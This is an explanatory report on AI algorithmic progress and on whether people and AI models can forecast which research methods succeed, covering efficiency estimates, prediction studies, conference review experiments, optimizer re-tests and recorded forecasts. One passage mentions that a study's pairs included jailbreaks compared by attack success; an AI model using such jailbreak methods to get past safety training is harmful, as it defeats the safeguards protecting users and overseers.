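*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into a single measure of capability and looks for newer models that match older ones with less compute. Its estimates of these efficiency gains still vary widely, and there were too few suitable models to test whether the gains depend on scale.

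### What efficiency figures leave out

Many of the techniques behind frontier models barely affect the number of operations needed to reach a given loss. FlashAttention speeds up training without reducing the arithmetic, and tensor parallelism makes larger models possible without reducing the operations needed to train them. An analysis that divides progress between algorithms and compute will therefore attribute much of the gain from this engineering to compute.

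Stability is also hard to express as a gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.67 for AdamW over gradient descent with small batches, where the program adjusted the model after every few examples. With batches of more than 128 examples, they found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using gradient descent. Large batches make it easier to share training among many chips, so AdamW's benefit to a frontier developer is probably larger than 1.67. The researchers who ran the September experiment similarly suspected that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible.

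Methods for handling long inputs show almost no benefit in tests on short passages. DeepSeek-V4's compressed attention, for example, makes a million tokens practical to process but would not help much with 128. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes such methods as probably very important but does not estimate the size of their effect.

Post-training is harder still to include, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it. Ho's review for Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models brought a gain on difficult science and mathematics questions equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in training compute. That figure does not count the much greater computation these models use to answer each question. Ho suspects that reasoning training would not have helped a model as small as GPT-2. That fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning needs a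 model that already succeeds some of the time, and suggests that reasoning training is scale-dependent too.

If the older method cannot reach the new performance with any amount of compute, the gain has no finite value. A measured gain of 2 or 10 means only that the new method needs less compute to do something the old method could already do, so someone looking for a new dangerous ability would need to test for the ability itself.

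A public disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 centered on some of these gaps. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of 2.14. Pachocki argued that a model's intelligence comes mainly from being trained to predict a very large body of data. Under the proposal, developers could agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

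OpenAI also published the losses of 13 of its pretrained models on a collection of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The loss figures alone cannot show whether the acceleration came from more compute, better data or better algorithms.

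Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called pretraining loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But as the basis for a limit, it misses the effects of reinforcement learning and is easy to game. A limit on loss alone would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous.

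The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, so anyone tracking only the loss would have missed the entire improvement on a broad index of capability, where GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5.

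## Controlled tests of whether researchers can pick the ideas that work

Researchers can run an ablation only after somebody has built the technique, but anyone who practises differential progress has to judge an idea much earlier, from a description or at best a new paper. Several groups have tested how well people and AI systems make such judgments, usually by asking for predictions and comparing them with measured results.

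### Experts against a fine-tuned model

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 researchers in natural language processing which of two methods had done better on a set of benchmarks (standard tests). They built the pairs in four steps:

1. A language model read recent conference papers and listed the methods that each paper compared, with their scores.
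2. It wrote a description of each method without mentioning any results. For older methods it worked from the paper that had introduced them.
3. The researchers paired methods only if the same paper had compared them, since two papers might use different data or settings.
4. The method that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

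Students then checked the test pairs against the original papers. This left 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 older ones for training. Every test pair included at least one method published after the training data cutoff of GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model used in the study.

The experts judged 45 of the test pairs, on topics such as reasoning and handling long texts. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9 percent. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on the 6,000 older pairs and could search older papers was right on 29, or 64.4 percent. On the full test set, which also covered fields such as computer vision and robotics, it was right 77 percent of the time.

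With only 45 pairs, these figures are very uncertain. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for the experts is √(0.489 × 0.511/45), or about 7.5 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 34 to 63 percent, so the experts might have been worse than random guessing or had a modest but useful skill. The model's interval runs from 50 to 78 percent.

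The two intervals overlap, and whether the seven-pair gap means much depends on how often the experts and the model disagreed. If they disagreed on 21 pairs and the model was right on 14 of those, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The 77 percent figure is much more reliable because it comes from 1,585 pairs, but no human judged the full set.

Wen and colleagues also calculated a more generous human score by counting only the best of the five experts on each topic, which gave 60 percent. This is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because they picked the best experts using the same pairs they scored them on. Each topic had nine pairs on average, and if five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of the five would get about 69 percent right on average.

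GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent before fine-tuning, which may reflect some ability, although Wen and colleagues describe it as no better than guessing. They asked the model about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted it wrong if its answer changed. Guessing independently each time would score 25 percent under that rule. The experts saw each pair only once, so the model's test was stricter than theirs.

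### Why a close pair is a hard test

Both methods in a pair had usually worked well enough to publish, and the difference between them could be small. That makes the task harder than recognising a major advance, which by definition beats the alternatives by a wide margin. The experts also had to decide without seeing any results, whereas translation researchers in 2017 could read the transformer's test scores.

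Spotting a major advance is also a different task, because major advances are rare. A person could be excellent at choosing the better of two methods and still be of little use for finding them. Someone who guesses between two methods is right half the time. Suppose instead that a reader goes through 1,000 papers, one of which contains a technique that every frontier model will later use. If the reader has a 90 percent chance of recognising that paper and wrongly picks 10 percent of the rest, they will choose about 100 wrong papers, and fewer than one in a hundred of their choices will be the right one.

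So the experts' score of 48.9 percent doesn't establish whether anyone could have recognised the transformer, and a score of 90 percent wouldn't have either. The result is most relevant to a funder or laboratory choosing between two reasonable-looking proposals.

### Scores before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested predictions about ideas that nobody had yet tried. In an earlier study, experts had scored proposals for new ways of prompting language models, some written by researchers and others by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and writing a short paper about it. New reviewers then scored the papers from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a researcher or Claude had produced the idea.

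| Ideas | Score | Before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (19) | Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| AI (24) | Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Human (19) | Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| AI (24) | Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas as proposals but slightly lower after people had tried them, though the later difference was not statistically significant when each idea was given one average score. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea was "pretty hard to predict" and that everything depended on the experiments. Reviewers of the finished papers could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, or when the experiments had left out an obvious comparison.

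The correlations matter more for forecasting. The average effectiveness score of the human ideas hardly changed, but their individual scores beforehand were almost uncorrelated with their scores afterwards (0.02). With only 19 ideas, the 95 percent interval for that correlation runs from about −0.44 to 0.47, so a moderate ability to predict is still possible. Reviewers also disagree about finished papers, which would lower the correlation even if the first scores had been excellent forecasts.

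Wen and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on ideas from the same project, pairing each with the older method it was meant to beat. The model picked the better method in 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6 percent. These results had never been online, so the model could not have seen them in training. But the 95 percent interval runs from 47 to 80 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

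### Two committees for the same paper

Peer reviewers have more information than these experts did, because they read a finished paper with its results. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, twice sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees to see whether they would reach the same decision.

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, reviewed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported nearly the same result for the 2021 conference, which was more than five times as large. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 percent. Committees accepting papers at random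 at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35 percent.

The two committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 of the duplicated papers for the prominent talks reserved for the strongest work, and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Authors were no more reliable at judging their own papers. The typical author gave a paper about a 70 percent chance of acceptance, when roughly a quarter of papers got in. When co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed roughly a third of the time.

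Two committees might disagree because one values rigour and the other originality, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that reviewers can't recognise important work. Cortes and Lawrence therefore counted citations seven years after the 2014 conference. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they found elsewhere, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

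Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. Selection probably explains part of this. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and about half of the variation in a typical score was one reviewer's personal opinion, so the differences between accepted papers' scores were mostly noise.

But reviewers had also answered a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact, and those answers predicted citations only a little better. Their correlation with citations was 0.16, which means they explained less than 3 percent of the variation. The reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than either score, with a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations.

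Authors may know things about their papers that reviewers don't. At ICML 2023, another large machine learning conference, an experiment's organisers asked authors who had submitted several papers to rank their own submissions. *Rejoinder* (2026), a reply to commentaries on that experiment, reports that the rankings strongly predicted later citations. Authors only have to compare a few papers whose weaknesses they already know, which is much easier than comparing strangers' work. The follow-up, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), also found that citations were uneven. Half of the submissions it traced had at least 4 citations, the average was nearly 15, and the most-cited paper had 979.

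Citation counts only roughly measure what matters to differential progress. Researchers cite a paper for its dataset, its survey of the field or its mistakes, and a technique can spread through company code without many citations. Reviewers who can't predict citations might still predict which methods developers will use, but nobody has tested that at these conferences.

### Testing published improvements again

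Even published results can mislead someone trying to work out which methods will last. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase. They matched each version to a standard 223-million-parameter transformer, giving it about the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. After pretraining, they tested the models on language understanding, summarization and question answering, and separately trained each design to translate.

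Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mostly small adjustments, designs that used more parameters or ran more slowly, or methods that researchers had developed in the same codebase. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the reimplementations, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct. Narang's team had kept training settings fixed, which might have been unfair to some designs, so they tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* that 23 of the 25 still did worse than the ordinary model.

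The methods that passed included SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixture-of-experts layers, all of which are now common in frontier models. By early 2021, then, a careful experiment with a fairly small model had picked out several techniques that lasted. But some other designs that passed, such as product key memory, did not become standard. The experiment also wasn't entirely independent, because Noam Shazeer, who helped develop both SwiGLU and sparse mixture-of-experts layers, was a co-author.

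Zhao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes and a model of 1.2 billion parameters. They first trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points to see how much its score on 12 benchmarks varied by chance. Chance matters here because testing 19 useless changes at the usual 5 percent threshold gives a 62 percent chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.95¹⁹).

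After a correction for the number of tests, two changes were better than the ordinary model, five were worse, and the other twelve were not clearly different. Models with one of the two better changes then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The seven other promising changes tested at that size still helped, but their ranking changed. The one that ranked first among all the designs at the smaller size fell to sixth, and the one that ranked seventh came first.

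Two of the five failures were ideas that leading companies went on to use. Attention residuals, the part of Kimi K3 that draws on the outputs of earlier layers, lowered the average score by 6 points. Hyper-connections, the widened residual connections that DeepSeek-V4 uses in a stabilised form, lowered it by 2 points and failed to train at the larger size. Zhao and colleagues tested simplified, untuned versions of both, and they acknowledge that some failures might become useful at larger scales. A developer who relied on this test would have dropped both ideas, another case in which a small experiment did not show what a method can do in a large model.

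Optimizers have a similar history. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Kaiyue Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives. (Jiaxin Wen, who led the study with the 25 experts, is a different researcher.) The inventors of many of these alternatives had claimed they were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but many of the earlier comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only its learning rate made it up to twice as fast on a small model, enough to cancel a claimed twofold advantage. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast for models with 100 million parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

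Muon was among the fastest, but *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), another careful comparison from the same month, ranked two other optimizers above it. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Their batches had at least 400,000 tokens, while the other team did its most thorough tuning with batches of 100,000 or fewer. DeepSeek followed Moonshot and adopted Muon for V4, which a reader who took the 1.1 figure as a forecast might not have expected.

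These re-tests also cast some doubt on the labels in the study with the 25 experts. That study counted one method as better than another if it had won in the paper that compared them, and researchers usually want their own method to win. Some of the experts' mistakes may have been correct judgments about methods whose advantage would disappear in a fairer test.

### AI systems as predictors

Since 2025, several teams have tried to make AI systems better at this kind of prediction. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick the higher-ranked method in each pair. It was right 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which was not trained for the task. As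 in the earlier study, an answer counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two methods was reversed.

The main result is a forecast only in a loose sense, because the test methods came from the same years and largely the same leaderboards as the training methods. The model could have learned what tended to win on a particular leaderboard. On newer results from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, it scored 45.7 percent, about the same as GPT-5. A version trained by reinforcement learning reached 67.5 percent on the pairs that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had built, which is better evidence of a general skill. Its explanations were less impressive, because they sometimes gave a method's being more recent as a reason to prefer it, although the descriptions included no dates.

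In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three AI models proposed changes to programs for eight data science competitions and then carried them out. Five models predicted how much each of 269 changes would raise or lower the score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It got the direction right 82 percent of the time, and its predictions shared about half of their variation with the results (R² = 0.49). Kimi K3 got the direction right 69 percent of the time, with an R² of 0.13. The researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, which probably made the direction easier to guess than if every change had been meant to improve the score.

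All five models predicted smaller effects than the largest ones that occurred. When a change improved the score by two units, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. Any sensible forecaster who can't tell which ideas will do exceptionally well has to predict something between an ordinary result and an exceptional one, though Bansal and colleagues call this underestimation. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one unit, the average result was about 0.8 (calculated from their figures as 0.49 divided by the slope of 0.61), so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too large. The exceptional results, which matter most to anyone looking for a major advance, were hard to foresee.

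Experience with similar experiments seems to help. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a model records of pretraining experiments from three open projects and had it choose among possible changes in a fourth. The records cut its regret, the shortfall between the option it chose and the best one available, by 78 percent. Adding this kind of knowledge could help more than switching models or allowing longer reasoning. Large companies have far more of these records than anyone else, so they may be able to predict results that outsiders can't.

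Researchers rarely have to rely on a single prediction, because they can try something, look at the result and choose again. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and AI models do this by having 24 human experts and 20 AI models direct experiments on eight AI research problems. The same AI programmer carried out everyone's instructions, and each attempt had 40 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). By late 2026, AI models were often better than experts at choosing the next experiment on problems like these, where feedback comes quickly. The experts, however, could not use AI to plan their experiments.

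### Success is a different question from danger

The people and models in these experiments could predict to some extent which methods work. They were least accurate when they had only a description and the alternatives were close, and they improved when they trained on past results or could run a small experiment. These results make confident predictions about a single paper hard to justify, though whole research directions may be easier to forecast.

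The experiments measured benchmark scores, reviewers' opinions, citations or training speed. None tested whether a method would contribute to a dangerous capability. Some of the pairs in the 2025 study compared jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, but only on how often each attack succeeded.

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment came closest to testing judgments about harm, because reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that one committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Ethical concerns include much besides dangerous capabilities, and reviewers were unsure what to flag. But a laboratory that relied on one such committee to catch worrying papers would have missed most of those that the other flagged.

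Danger could be easier to predict than success in some cases. A reader may be quite sure how people would use a new method for finding software flaws without knowing whether it will work. By contrast, an experiment can show that a new optimizer or a change to attention works but leave open which of its many uses will matter.

AI that is better at predicting research results might help people choose protective research that is likely to succeed. It would also help anyone trying to make models more capable. Choosing good experiments is a large part of automating AI research, which is a dangerous capability.

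## Surveys and recorded forecasts about research directions

Judging a whole research field may be easier than choosing between two similar methods. Researchers have recorded their views on research directions in surveys, bets, ratings and forecasting contests, and some of those views are now old enough to check.

### Two surveys on scaling

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out. It analysed answers from 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5 percent of all the researchers who met that criterion. Nearly three quarters were academics, and 58 percent were in the United States. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then guessed how many of their colleagues would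 agree.

The survey included a strong version of the case for scaling, which was that established techniques, given as much compute and data as could exist this century, would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application" in the field. Only 17 percent of respondents agreed, but on average they guessed that 47 percent would, the largest such gap in the survey. On whether "the field focuses too much on scaling up machine learning models", 72 percent agreed, and the average guess was 58 percent. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems.

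Only the guesses about colleagues can be scored today, and many were badly wrong. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error. The statement about scaling can't be scored yet because it covers the rest of the century and it is unclear what counts as an established technique. RLHF and STaR, for example, were both public at the time of the survey, but few people had used either. Scaled transformers now translate, summarise and answer questions without hand-built linguistic structure. This is evidence against the half who expected to need it, although a single example could still prove them right because they said only that *some* important problem would require it.

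In 2022, the field's public discussion suggested that about half of its researchers believed in scaling. Fewer did, but relying on that mistaken impression would have led to better predictions about the next four years than relying on what most researchers actually believed.

Michael and colleagues also asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most popular answer, at 33 percent, was problem formulation and task design, ahead of scaling and better algorithms. These respondents may have been partly right, since reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on choosing tasks that a computer can check. But "task design" is broad enough to fit many different successes.

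The second survey was part of a 2025 report on the future of AI research from AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers. According to the news site The Decoder, 475 people answered it, two thirds of them academics and just over half from North America. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

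That figure may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31 percent answered the questions on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world), and 36 percent answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the questions for the chapter on general intelligence, the 76 percent is based on about 150 to 170 people who were interested enough to reply.

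The question also had no deadline and no agreed definition of general intelligence, so nobody can yet say whether the majority was right. The meaning of "current approaches" was changing during the survey period too. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. Respondents who counted its long reasoning as a current approach were answering a different question from those who considered only larger pretrained models.

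### Competing bets from 2015 to 2020

Laboratories' spending also shows what they expect. Between 2015 and 2020, well-funded groups pursued at least four different routes to general AI.

One research direction was to train agents in games. Researchers hoped that agents would acquire general skills by mastering harder and harder environments. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. In 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform on which a single agent could practise on over a thousand games and other programs, but later abandoned it. OpenAI's agents beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, but they could play only that game.

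Other researchers wanted AI to design AI. In 2016 Zoph and Le at Google used 800 GPUs to search automatically for good network architectures. Jeff Clune argued in 2019 that the fastest path to general AI might be a system that learned to invent its own architectures, learning rules and training environments. The same year, another Google team used evolutionary search to find an improved transformer, but their version did not become standard.

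A third group took ideas from the brain. In 2017 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced capsule networks, in which groups of artificial neurons represent an object's position and orientation as well as its presence. The company Vicarious used a model inspired by the visual cortex that learned to solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles on websites, from very few examples.

The fourth bet was on larger language models. Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's, told an audience in 2014 that a very big network trained on a large dataset was guaranteed to succeed. According to *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, Dario Amodei wrote a long internal document around 2018 arguing for the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. The author also recalls Jan Leike telling DeepMind's safety team in 2019, on similar grounds, that he expected transformative progress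 within about six years. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, was almost the only other person there who was sympathetic.

These early believers deserve credit, but they left less written evidence of their foresight than their reputation suggests. Amodei never released the document, so outsiders can't check what it predicted. Gwern Branwen's essay on the scaling hypothesis is public and detailed, but Branwen wrote it in 2020 in response to GPT-3, when much of the evidence was already available. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the long run, which would have supported work on game-playing agents as much as work on language models.

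By late 2026, the four bets had contributed very different things to frontier models:

| Bet | What frontier models use |
|---|---|
| Agents trained in games | Reinforcement learning methods such as PPO, in post-training |
| Self-designed architectures | Swish, a function inside SwiGLU |
| Brain-inspired designs of the period | No major component |
| Scaled language models | The pretrained model itself |

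Google researchers found Swish by automated search in 2017, though others had already described the same function. SwiGLU, which uses Swish, brought only a small gain in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Automated architecture design may still succeed now that language models can write code. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with evolutionary search, had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent.

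The judgment of game research depends even more on the date. In 2021, it had produced impressive game-playing systems that were no use for anything else, and OpenAI had just closed its robotics team. In 2025, reinforcement learning was central to the best reasoning models. The people who bet on games were right that models would need to learn from trial and error, but they expected this learning to start from scratch, when it needed to start from a pretrained language model.

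Nobody kept a list of confident bets as researchers made them, so we can't calculate how often confidence was justified. People remember Sutskever's talk because of what followed. There must have been many equally confident talks about other methods, but few people have any reason to look them up. OpenAI employed several of the people now famous for believing in scale, but that belief was not enough to identify what to scale. Between 2016 and 2019, OpenAI put large efforts into Universe, Dota and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. Its Dota agents were a scaling success too, since OpenAI built them mainly by running PPO with vastly more compute.

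### A wager on the transformer

A few people have made forecasts with fixed terms about a research direction. Jonathan Frankle bet Sasha Rush that on January 1, 2027, a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the best results on most benchmarked language tasks. Traders in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market that follows the wager, have put the chance at 64 percent. Nineteen forecasters put the chance at 98 percent on a similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024).

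Frankle looks likely to win the bet, since DeepSeek-V4 and the other leading open models keep the transformer's overall structure. People could still dispute how much of a transformer developers can replace before it stops being "transformer-like", because most of Kimi K3's attention layers use linear attention, which originated separately in recurrent networks. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against transformers because they expected researchers to turn from new architectures to reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO.

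Even if Frankle clearly wins, that would show only that people can predict an established design will last a few more years. Someone trying to slow dangerous progress needs to recognise the design that will replace the transformer while it is still one of many alternatives.

### Critch's ratings of ten research areas

The closest thing to a recorded forecast by subfield is Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020). Critch scored ten areas for how much new work in them would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. All scores are out of ten, and he called them entirely subjective.

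| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
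| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of decision-making agents, and computational social choice studies how algorithms can combine many people's preferences into group decisions. Critch favoured areas that would help governments and the public make realistic demands of AI companies. For example, a regulator can more easily require companies to explain their systems' decisions if researchers have already published methods for doing so.

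Preference learning, the research behind RLHF, shared the lowest score. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers well enough to make products they would want to use and advertisements they would click on, which would help companies release products faster. He made the same objection to alignment research in general, which tries to make AI systems do what their users or developers want. He wrote that progress in alignment "hastens the pace at which high-powered AI systems will be rolled out", which leaves less time to negotiate treaties on their use. He compared this concern to one he had in 2011, when he concluded from a talk by Andrew Ng that deep learning was about to take off.

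He published this on a forum for alignment researchers and apologised in advance to anyone it might offend. Sixteen months later, OpenAI described InstructGPT. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and *What just happened?* calls its launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. People still disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, but preference learning grew quickly, and companies used it to make products people wanted. Critch named the right area for largely the right reason, although the most important product was an assistant rather than better-targeted advertising.

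Critch's other low scores match later developments less clearly. He also gave robustness research one point, because companies needed reliable products and would pay for the work anyway. Models have since become more robust, but this seems to come more from broader pretraining than from the field's methods. He thought multi-agent reinforcement learning would mostly help companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. Companies now run groups of agents, but they build them largely by giving language models tools and instructions. He expected companies to find that interpretability was a crucial bottleneck in product development. Several leading companies have hired interpretability teams, but none of the 36 pretraining techniques in Barnett's catalogue came from that field.

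The scores also reflect more than capability spillover. An area could score low because it would speed up AI, because companies would do the work anyway, or because Critch thought it addressed the wrong risk. He worried mostly about societies with many people and many AI systems, while preference learning typically involves one person and one system. A reader who took every score of one or two as a warning about capabilities would have been clearly right about one area out of three. The table also leaves out language modelling and computer systems, which supplied 30 of Barnett's techniques, because Critch chose areas that people interested in safety might consider joining.

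The case against preference learning also contains a tension. Critch gave it a neglect score of 1 in 2020 because the advertising industry was already paying for it. If so, one more safety researcher in the field would have added little to safety, but would also have done little to speed up products. That researcher's work could have had a large counterfactual effect only if industry was not about to do the same work. This may have been true of applying preference learning to large language models, and Critch did say that its use in reinforcement learning was fairly new.

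### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI made a more public forecast about danger in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 and released only the smallest of four versions. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It released the next two versions in May and August. By November, when it released the full model with 1.5 billion parameters, it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

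OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried that people would misuse fluent generated text. It was probably wrong about GPT-2, whose longer texts tended to wander, but it had a point about later models. Since 2024, OpenAI has repeatedly reported closing the accounts of propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT. Today's standard examples of dangerous capabilities were not among its main concerns in 2019, and its forecast did not cover how many other skills would come from training a larger model to predict text.

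The delay was also short. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. That was six months after OpenAI's announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Meanwhile, anyone could read OpenAI's paper, which described the method and reported that even the largest model had not learned all it could from its training text. That finding was probably more useful than the parameters to a rival deciding whether to build a larger model.

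### Forecasting how fast capability grows

Most scored forecasts concern the speed of progress. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two difficult tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they greatly underestimated progress, both in this contest and in a follow-up for 2023. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecast for mid-2022 was about 13 percent, but the best model scored 50 percent.

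That model was Google's Minerva. Its developers took a large language model, trained it further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out its reasoning, and chose the most common answer from many attempts. A contestant might have correctly predicted 50 percent without foreseeing this combination of methods, or identified written reasoning as the important idea of 2022 and still been far off on the score.

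A larger contest in 2022 had 169 participants, some of them experts on particular risks and others superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

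These forecasters expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the program either, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly.

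Newer forecasts of AI progress have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions of 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who tended to expect very rapid progress. They answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). OpenAI announced its o3 model during those weeks, so later respondents had already seen some of the year's progress.

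| Test | Best score before o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

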